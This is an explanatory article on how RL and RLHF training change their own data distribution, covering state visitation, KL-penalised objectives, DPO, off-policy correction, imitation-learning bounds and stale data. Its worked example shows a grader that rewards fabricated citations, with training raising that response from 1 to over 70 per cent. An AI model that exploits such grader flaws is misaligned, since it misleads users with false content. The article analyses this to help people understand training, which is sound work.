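# Training data that the policy generates: distributional claims in reinforcement learning and RLHF

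## Why reinforcement learning has no fixed training distribution

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring procedure rates the result, and an update makes the actions that scored well more probable. Robots and game-playing programs have long learned this way. Large language models have done so at scale since 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the score comes from a second model trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Newer training stages often replace that second model with a rule-based check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

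In all of these set-ups, the model generates much of its own training data, so each update to the model also changes the data. Anyone who claims to have tested such a model "in distribution" is using a term from supervised learning, where it refers to a single training distribution.

### What supervised learning holds still

In supervised learning a developer gathers examples, each an input $x$ paired with the right output $z$, from some source with distribution $D$. Emails with the label "spam" or "not spam" are a typical case. Training then searches for parameters $\theta$ (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that make the average loss small:

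$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), z)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction and $\ell$ measures how wrong it is. The parameters $\theta$ appear only inside the brackets, so training a spam filter changes its predictions but not the emails it is trained on.

"In distribution" then means that the test examples are drawn from $D$ by the same procedure as the training examples. A developer can ensure this by setting aside a random tenth of the dataset before training starts. If a finished model scores between 0 and 1 on each of $n$ fresh draws from $D$, its average on those draws lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ of its true average over $D$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a thousand held-out emails and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 0.043. A filter that gets 90 per cent of them right therefore gets roughly 86 to 94 per cent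 right on emails from $D$ in general, but this margin does not apply to emails from anywhere else.

### Where the parameters sit in the objective

Reinforcement learning replaces the predictor with a policy. A policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the model treated as a probability distribution over actions given the state, which is the model's current input. A rollout is a complete sequence of actions sampled from the policy, and the reward is the score that the rollout earns. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to text in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is added to the end of the old state to form the new one. The reward is typically zero until the response is complete, when the model receives a single score.

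Write $P(x)$ for the distribution of prompts and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x),\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Now $\theta$ appears under the expectation sign, in the distribution that the responses come from, instead of inside the brackets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* that in supervised learning the sample distribution stays fixed and the loss changes with the predictor, while in reinforcement learning the reward function stays fixed and the sample distribution changes.

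Suppose an assistant receives one prompt, a question about a drug's side effects, and can give three responses. Response A is short and correct, response B is longer and also correct, and response C is long and cites studies that do not exist. The policy initially produces them with probabilities 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The grader, which cannot check citations, gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 3, so the expected reward is $0.38 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 3 = 0.44$. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.295, 0.508 and 0.197, the expected reward rises to 1.10. The grader still scores each response as it did before, so the whole gain comes from the change in how often the policy produces each one.

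The same fact shows in the gradient, the direction in which training nudges the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x),\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

To estimate this average, a developer needs responses sampled from the current $\pi_\theta$. Each training step changes $\theta$, so the responses used for one step come from the wrong distribution for the next.

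According to Wang and colleagues, the margin in the statistical guarantee carries over to a fixed policy, with rollouts in place of emails. During training, though, the policy depends on the rollouts already drawn, and the distribution of rollouts depends on the policy, so the margin no longer applies as it stands. Holding out a test set is also awkward, because rollouts set aside early in the run came from a policy that training has since replaced. A developer can always stop and draw a thousand fresh rollouts, but their average describes only the policy at that moment, on those prompts.

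In reinforcement learning, some of what determines the training data changes with the policy, but the developer still chooses a good deal of it. A claim about the data is much easier to judge once these two parts are separated.

| The developer fixes | The policy determines |
|---|---|
| Which prompts or tasks appear, and how often | Which responses appear, and how often |
| The rules of the environment, such as what a tool returns for a given call | Which states the model reaches, and so which of those rules ever come into play |
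| The grader: a test suite, a rule, or a reward model for the current round | Which outputs the grader has to score |
| The instructions to human labellers | Which pairs of responses the labellers compare |

The left-hand column is least reliable for long conversations. A user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so the developer fully controls only the opening prompt.

### Which states a policy visits

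The standard name for the moving part is the state-visitation distribution: how often a given policy reaches each state when it acts from the starting states. The definition in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024), a theoretical paper that separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning, works one step at a time. For step $h$,

$$d_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{P}^{\pi}[s_h = s]$$

the probability that a rollout of policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at that step. Another common version, which *GDI* (2021) uses, adds the steps together with weights that shrink over time:

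$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi}[s_t = s]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights sum to one. Language-model training commonly sets $\gamma = 1$, as Yang and colleagues note, which makes $1-\gamma$ zero. The step-by-step version is therefore the one to use for text.

It also takes a simple form there. Appending a token is deterministic, so once the prompt is given, all the randomness lies in the policy. The probability of reaching a particular partial text is

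$$d_t(x, y_{1:t}) = P(x)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1})$$

The developer supplies the first factor and the policy supplies the rest, except that when the model calls a tool, the tool's output joins the text and the environment contributes factors too. A change in the probability of one early token changes the probability of reaching every partial text that follows it. In the example, any partial text that occurs only within response C had a visitation probability of at most 0.02 before training. Afterwards, that probability can be ten times as high, even if the policy's behaviour within C has not changed.

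### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy if they are sampled from the policy that the developer is updating, and off-policy if they come from any other policy, including an older version of the same model.

The two algorithms that dominate language-model training, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), are not strictly on-policy in practice. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and rates each response against the group's average. Both algorithms sample a batch of responses from the current policy, take several gradient steps on the batch and then discard it. From the second step onwards, the batch comes from an older policy. Yang and colleagues still class both algorithms as on-policy, because the mismatch within one batch is small and the algorithms correct for it, and they describe current reinforcement learning on language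 models as "overwhelmingly on-policy".

Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each old sample by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The resulting estimate is exact on average but can be very noisy. If we use a thousand responses from the example's starting policy to estimate the trained policy's reward, about twenty are of type C, and each has a weight of nearly ten. More than half of the estimate then comes from those twenty responses. PPO and GRPO clip the weights to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to move the policy far on any one batch.

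Some methods deliberately go further off-policy by mixing in demonstrations from a stronger model or replaying successful rollouts from earlier in the run. Game-playing systems have long used replay, storing past experience in a buffer and sampling from it at random during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that random sampling breaks up the correlation between neighbouring steps of a rollout and lets the developer reuse data, but the samples are still not independent draws from one distribution.

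The choice between on-policy and off-policy learning can change the behaviour that a model learns. In the Cliff Walking exercise, which Yang and colleagues retell, the shortest path to a goal runs along a cliff edge, and the learner sometimes takes a random exploratory step. Q-learning, an off-policy method, learns the edge path because its updates assume a policy that takes no random steps. SARSA, an on-policy method, learns a longer path away from the edge because its value estimates include the effects of the learner's random steps.

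### RLHF, step by step

RLHF combines supervised learning and reinforcement learning, and the source of the data changes from step to step. This account follows *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict each token of those responses from the tokens before it. The dataset is fixed, and so are the states, since every partial text that the model receives as input in this step is the opening of a response that a demonstrator wrote. The result is a policy, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$.

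The developer then collects preference pairs by sampling two responses to each prompt from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and having a labeller mark the better one. In the running example, about forty of a thousand such pairs would include at least one response of type C, since $1 - 0.98^2 \approx 0.04$.

A reward model then learns to predict the labels. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, under which each response has a hidden score and the chance of winning depends on the difference:

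$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the example's rewards are such scores, labellers prefer B to A about 73 per cent of the time and C to A about 95 per cent. Adding 5 to all three scores would change neither figure, so preference data can only fix differences between scores. Training picks the reward function $r_\phi$ that makes the observed labels most probable, by minimising

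$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preferred responses $y_w$ and rejected ones $y_l$. This is ordinary supervised learning, and "in distribution" has its ordinary meaning for the reward model: pairs from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, on prompts like those in $\mathcal{D}$.

Policy training comes last. The policy starts as a copy of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, generates responses, receives scores from the reward model and shifts towards the responses that score well. Nearly all versions add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ itself:

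$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x),\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi_\theta$, measured in nats, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

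The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose the reward model has learned the example's scores of 0, 1 and 3, and set $\beta = 1$. The formula turns 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 into 0.295, 0.508 and 0.197, which are the figures from earlier. Expected reward is 1.10, the divergence is 0.39 nats, and the objective comes to 0.71. A policy that always gave response C would earn a reward of 3 but pay 3.91 nats for it, for a total of −0.91. Without the penalty it would win outright. So the penalty does real work here, and C still goes from one response in fifty to one in five.

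The policy therefore generates training data for both itself and the reward model. During policy training, it learns from its own rollouts. Its responses also enter the preference data whenever the developer asks labellers to judge responses from the newer policy and trains the next reward model on their answers. In the example, a second round of a thousand pairs would include about 355 with a response of type C, compared with 40 in the first. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model influences the policy, and the policy determines the distribution of the reward model's training data.

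Developers vary in how often they close that loop. Casper and colleagues write that RLHF in practice repeats its steps, but also that with language models the steps often run one after another, with new labels collected only after a period of policy training. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, include the repetition in their definition, in which a person in the loop keeps refining the objective. Single-round projects are also called RLHF, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone which policy produced the preference data. RLHF is also now only one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the grader is typically a check on the answer. That last stage needs no preference data, and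 only the rollouts depend on the policy.

### DPO, where the data stay put

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. Its derivation takes the exact form of the best policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. DPO then minimises, on average over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$,

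$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln\Big(1 + \big(\rho_\theta(y_l)/\rho_\theta(y_w)\big)^{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

which is small when the preferred response has gained more than the rejected one.

In DPO, the parameters appear only inside the brackets, so training on a fixed dataset has a fixed training distribution, as it does for a spam filter. A held-out tenth of the pairs is therefore an in-distribution test of how well the policy ranks such pairs. But the policy's own responses drift away from the pairs. DPO has the same optimal policy as the KL-penalised objective, so with ideal data the example again ends with C at about 20 per cent, while C remains 2 per cent of the responses in the dataset. The pairs may not even come from the starting policy. Rafailov and colleagues expect users to prefer public preference datasets to collecting their own, and suggest a way to build a substitute reference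 policy when the original is unavailable.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, object that developers collect preference pairs before training and never update them as the model changes. They propose a form of online DPO in which the pairs come from the policy itself. At each iteration, the current model produces two responses to a prompt, a second language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a step on the usual DPO loss for that pair. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that the second model replaces human labellers because people would cost too much at that pace.

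Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies that differed only in whether the responses came from a fixed dataset (offline) or from the current policy (online). They used the same prompts, the same loss (a close relative of DPO's) and the same set of hyperparameters to choose from. The online runs had no extra human information, since the model that labelled their pairs was trained on the same preference dataset that the offline runs used directly. On four public datasets, online training generally did better at any given KL divergence from the starting policy. It also reached a higher peak on all four, though by a smaller margin on two of them. The comparisons used a separate preference model as a proxy for human judgment, and the policies were T5 models well short of the state of the art even then,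 so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems.

They also found that the offline policies were better than the online ones at distinguishing the preferred response from the rejected one, but worse at generating responses. A good test score on the fixed pairs was an in-distribution result and a poor guide to the text the policy went on to produce.

### What a run log records

After a training run the developer has a log: every prompt, response and reward, in order. The file no longer changes, and it looks like a supervised dataset. The difference lies in how it came about. With one response per update, the probability of a log of $K$ responses is

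$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} P(x_k)\,\pi_{\theta_k}(y_k\mid x_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, x_k, y_k, r_k)$$

where $U$ is the update rule. Each response comes from a different policy, and each policy depends on the responses before it. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) describes the same loop in words: policy learning depends on the samples collected so far, and these in turn set the sampling probability of the data still to come. Inside a single rollout there is a further dependence, because each state grows out of the last. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses that one for robots, whose successive positions physics ties together.

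Pooling the logged responses gives a distribution that nobody chose. Suppose the log holds three batches of a thousand responses to the example prompt, from moments when the policy gave response C with probability 2, 7 and 20 per cent. About 290 of the 3,000 responses are of type C, just under 10 per cent, which matches none of the three policies. The update after the last batch produces a fourth policy, and if the developer releases that one, the log contains none of its responses.

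A second run with the same starting model, prompts and grader but a different random seed would sample different early responses. Those responses would lead to different updates, so later responses would come from different policies. A log of a million responses from one run is therefore a single observation of what this kind of training tends to produce.

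## Working out how far an update moves the data

The difference between two successive policies in a run depends on the training scores and the strength of the KL penalty. For a single prompt, a short calculation gives the exact size of the change. The calculation is harder for longer rollouts, because a change in an early action can take the policy into states it has rarely visited.

### One prompt, three responses

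The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty takes only a few lines to derive. Fix one prompt, leave it out of the notation, and write $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, which is also the reference. The objective is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

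Let $Z$ be the sum of the terms $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Dividing each term by $Z$ gives the distribution in the earlier formula:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective then equals $\beta\ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Statisticians call the change from the reference policy to $\pi^*$ an exponential tilt. It multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, whatever the other responses are.

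In another version of the example about a drug's side effects, the starting policy gives the short answer, A, with probability 0.90, the fuller answer, B, with 0.09, and the answer with invented citations, C, with 0.01. The scores are still 0, 1 and 3, and $\beta$ is still 1. The true order of quality, from best to worst, is B, A, C, so the reward model ranks A and B correctly relative to each other but gives the highest score to C, the worst answer.

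The tilt multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.201. Dividing each by their sum, 1.346, gives the second row below. For the third row, the developer makes the new policy the reference and trains again with the same reward model.

| | A | B | C | Expected score | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0 |
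| After one round | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| After two rounds | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.720 | 2.28 | 2.84 |

The prompt is the same in every row. The flawed answer goes from 1 per cent of responses to about 14 per cent, and then to nearly 75 per cent. A third round would take it to 97 per cent.

B's share rises and then falls, although B is the best answer and its score never changes. A response gains probability only if its score is above $\beta\ln Z$. In the first round that threshold is 0.30, below B's score of 1. By the second round C has become common enough to raise the threshold to 1.43, so B loses probability.

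The second round also moves the policy much further than the first. As the penalty weakens, $1/\beta$ grows, and the expected score rises with it at a rate equal to the variance of the score under the current policy. That variance is 0.17 at the start, when almost every response scores 0, and 1.13 after one round. A rare, high-scoring response therefore has little effect until training makes it more common.

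The choice of reference matters as much as the number of rounds. If the developer kept the original policy as the reference in round two, the optimum would be the same as in round one, and a policy already at that optimum would stay there. Resetting the reference to the round-one policy is equivalent to running a single round with $\beta$ cut in half. Resetting also makes the drift easy to underestimate. The second round's divergence from its own reference is only 0.85 nats, so a developer who added up the rounds would get 1.19 nats, when the divergence from the original policy is 2.84.

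The formula describes perfect optimisation on one prompt. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, training on one prompt changes the responses to others. Developers also can't list every possible response, so they estimate the divergence from a sample of the new policy's responses.

### When each action changes the next state

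The calculation above treats a response as one choice. Over many steps, the policy's actions also determine which states it faces next. The performance difference lemma, from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), separates the effect of an update on actions from its effect on states.

Write $V_t^\pi(s)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ at step $t$ onwards, and $Q_t^\pi(s,a)$ for the same quantity if the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. The advantage $A_t^\pi(s,a) = Q_t^\pi(s,a) - V_t^\pi(s)$ is what the action gains over the policy's usual behaviour. For rollouts of $T$ steps, the difference in expected reward between a new policy $\pi'$ and an old policy $\pi$ is

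$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\pi'},\;a\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A_t^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

*Beyond No Regret* (2021) sets out the standard proof, which takes a rollout of the new policy and adds and subtracts the old policy's value at each state. These values cancel in a chain, leaving the old policy's advantage at each step.

This sum uses the old policy's advantages at the states the new policy visits. When making the update, the developer has data only from the states the old policy visited. A small example shows how much that data can mislead.

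Suppose the assistant decides whether to cite studies and, if so, whether to cite real ones or invent them. The true quality of an answer is 0 without citations, 1 with real citations and −3 with invented ones. The old policy cites studies in 1 per cent of its answers and invents them in a tenth of those answers. Its citing answers therefore average 0.6, so citing more makes sense. The update raises the citing rate to 50 per cent. But because the batch contained hardly any citing answers, the update also makes the second decision worse, and the new policy invents the studies in half of its citing answers.

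At the first step, the new policy gains 0.294. In the citing state it loses 1.6 relative to the old policy, and it reaches that state half the time, so the average loss is 0.8. The total change is −0.506. If the developer weights the same advantages by the old policy's visits, the loss of 1.6 gets a weight of only 1 per cent, and the forecast is a gain of 0.278.

Kakade and Langford's remedy is to go only part of the way. At every state, the updated policy mixes the old action probabilities with the proposed ones, giving weight $\alpha$ to the proposal. In the example, the change in quality is then $0.278\alpha - 0.784\alpha^2$. It is positive for $\alpha$ below about 0.35 and peaks at 0.025 when $\alpha$ is about 0.18. For the general case with discount factor $\gamma$, Kakade and Langford prove an improvement of at least

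$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma m}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is the proposed policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and $m$ is the size of its largest average advantage or disadvantage in any one state. For small steps, the gain grows with $\alpha$ and the possible damage with $\alpha^2$.

This is the reasoning behind the small steps of PPO and its predecessor TRPO, but neither algorithm takes steps small enough for the guarantee to apply. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, calculate that with $\gamma = 0.99$ the action probabilities in any state could shift by at most 0.25% per update for the guarantee to hold. They cite measurements in which TRPO and PPO kept the average KL divergence at around 0.05 nats per update, at least twenty times too large. The algorithms often work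 anyway, but the theory does not explain why, and a developer cannot use it to prove that an update was safe.

Sandhu and Parr propose moving the data instead of restricting how far the policy moves. Their method holds the policy being evaluated fixed while a second policy moves ahead and gathers experience in the states the next update is likely to reach. It makes the update once the value estimates have settled. Applied to PPO, the method matched or outperformed standard PPO on Atari games and simulated robot control while making much larger updates. However, it uses settling as a sign that the estimates are accurate, and they could settle on a wrong value.

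### How small errors compound

State shift also matters in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. In supervised fine-tuning, which is one example, the model trains on states the demonstrators reached but afterwards acts in states it reaches itself.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states. Over $T$ steps, the learner's expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 10. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\epsilon$, or 0.1.

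The extra factor of $T$ appears when a learner gets every step wrong after its first mistake because none of the demonstrations cover the states it then reaches. About 9.5 per cent of this learner's rollouts would contain a mistake, and those rollouts would go wrong for about half their length, giving an average of 4.9 wrong steps per rollout. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction problem whose exact formula gives 4.7 for the same values. In both cases, the learner would be 99.9 per cent accurate when tested on the expert's states.

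Their alternative, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), gathers data where the learner goes:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's own rollouts.
2. Run the learner and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

After enough iterations, the expected cost of the best policy in the sequence exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant that does not grow with $T$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is around 1 and $uT\epsilon$ is 0.1 in the example. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the rollout, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back to 10. The $\epsilon$ in this bound also differs from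 the earlier one. It is the error rate on the states that the learners visited during training, and getting it down to 0.001 may be harder. In tests on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier imitation methods.

Later theory has weakened the case against plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, and bounds the error over whole rollouts instead of adding it up step by step. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with the length of the rollout, and querying the expert on the learner's own states brings no general improvement. If the expert is stochastic, quadratic growth can return. In experiments on a simulated walker and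 an Atari game, the normalised shortfall did not increase with length, and the paper reports a similar but less clear-cut pattern for text generation.

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound is therefore a worst case for a developer who knows only the per-step error rate on the expert's states. To find out how badly a given fine-tuned model will do, the developer has to run it and score its rollouts.

### Why on-policy updates can keep change small

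Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains the model on states that the model itself reaches. Nie (2026) builds an account of post-training on this point in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, separating the source of the states from the source of the training signal. Supervised fine-tuning takes both from a dataset. Reinforcement learning takes its states from the current policy and its signal from a reward. On-policy distillation also takes its states from the current policy (the student), but takes its signal from another model (the teacher).

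Nie tested the idea by training a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, then checked for forgetting with two tests of unrelated knowledge, TruthfulQA and MMLU.

| Training run | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| Mild supervised fine-tuning | 0.512 | 0.295 | 0.444 |
| Aggressive supervised fine-tuning | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
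| On-policy distillation from the aggressive run | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 0.472 | 0.290 | 0.442 |

The distilled student beat its damaged teacher on all three tests. Nie's explanation is that the teacher still gave useful guidance from the student's states, while much of the damage lay in states the teacher itself tended to reach. But the mild fine-tuning run learned more maths than the reinforcement learning run and forgot no more. Nie chose the aggressive run's settings to provoke forgetting, so the table does not isolate the effect of where the states came from. It also covers only one small model and one target task.

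Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, using the same prompts. GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They then compared each method's best trade-offs between the new task and older abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on the older benchmarks hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was maths.

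The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained one, measured on the new task's prompts. A curve fitted to it explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification problem, where the researchers could train every model to convergence, and 71 per cent for the language models. In the toy problem, the size of the change in the weights explained between 34 and 58 per cent, depending on the measure.

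The divergence they used averages over the base model's responses, whereas the usual RLHF penalty averages over the trained policy's. The two can differ a lot, as in the three-response example, where after two rounds the RLHF version is 2.84 nats and theirs is 1.48. The RLHF version was only slightly worse as a predictor in the toy problem, at 93 per cent.

To find out why reinforcement learning moved the model less, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the science task. Two used the model's own samples and two used fixed data, and one objective in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy objectives reached the same accuracy as the fixed-data objectives with a smaller KL divergence, whether or not they used wrong answers. Well-chosen fixed data can also limit forgetting. In the toy problem, fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused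 even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

The exponential tilt shows why on-policy training with a pass-or-fail reward stays close to the starting policy. Suppose a checker passes A and B and fails C. Training on the samples that pass removes C and keeps A and B in their old proportions, with probabilities 0.909 and 0.091. Every response now passes, and the policy has moved only 0.01 nats. Fine-tuning on a dataset that contains only B also makes every response pass, but it moves the policy 2.41 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the passing policy closest to the start.

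A reward model's score gives a different result because it distinguishes between acceptable answers. With scores of 0, 1 and 3 and no penalty, only the policy that always gives C has the highest expected score, and it lies 4.6 nats from the starting policy. On-policy sampling makes each step start from what the policy already does, but it doesn't limit the total distance over many steps. Shenfeld and colleagues note that they tested only moderate-sized models and did not study methods that keep generating new data but train on it late.

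### How on-policy data go stale

That last gap matters because most large training runs use slightly outdated data. The causes and the ways to measure them vary.

| Cause | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Several gradient steps on one batch | Lag in optimiser steps; ratio of current to sampling probability |
| Generation and training at the same time | Lag of each token; effective sample size; KL divergence from the current policy |
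| Different software for sampling and training | Difference in each token's log-probability at identical weights |
| Converting text back into tokens | Whether the trainer's token sequence matches the sampler's |
| Some tasks finishing sooner than others | Share of completed rollouts from each task, against the planned share |

The simplest cause, already described for PPO and GRPO, is taking several gradient steps between rounds of sampling. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) defines lag as the number of optimiser steps between the policy that generated the data and the policy being trained. With 32 steps per round of sampling, the last step has a lag of 31.

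Clipping limits the damage, but only within each batch. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, use a variant that clips one ratio per response. It maximises the average of

$$\min\big(s\hat{A},\;\mathrm{clip}(s,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where $\hat{A}$ measures how well the response scored against others to the same prompt, and $s$ compares its probability now with its probability when the batch was sampled. Once $s$ passes $1+c$ for a good response, the expression stops growing and the response no longer pulls on the policy.

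If we treat response C as a single action and set $c = 0.2$, C stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches 0.012. Clipping slows the policy's shift toward C but does not change its direction. If every batch raised C's probability exactly to that batch's clipping limit, the probability would still pass 0.149 after 15 batches and 0.720 after 24.

For real responses, $s$ is also a geometric mean over tokens. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1 per cent more probable, $s$ is only 1.01, but the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as probable.

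Waiting for the slowest response in a batch leaves hardware idle, so many systems generate and train at the same time. PipelineRL sends new weights to the generators after every optimiser step, even in the middle of a response. The start of a long response may then come from a policy dozens of steps older than the one that generated its end. Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems this way, and the model reached the same reward about twice as fast as their conventional baseline with 32 steps per batch. They partly simulated that baseline, so the speed-up is an estimate. Conventional training learned equally well per sample with 8 or 16 steps per batch, became slower and unstable at 32, and diverged at 64.

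Lag turned out to be a poor guide to how stale the data were. PipelineRL had a higher maximum lag than any of the stable baselines, yet by another measure its data were about as close to on-policy as those of the 8-step baseline. That measure is the effective sample size. For $N$ old responses with importance-sampling weights $w_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}$$

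The effective sample size (ESS), as a fraction of the batch size, is 1 for fresh data and falls towards 0 as a few responses come to dominate. In the three-response example, a thousand responses from the starting policy are equivalent to about 320 fresh ones after one round and 19 after two. Small batches can make the ESS look too high. A batch of 100 responses from the starting policy has a 37 per cent chance of containing no C, and the estimated ESS after one round is then about 0.85, although the true value is 0.32.

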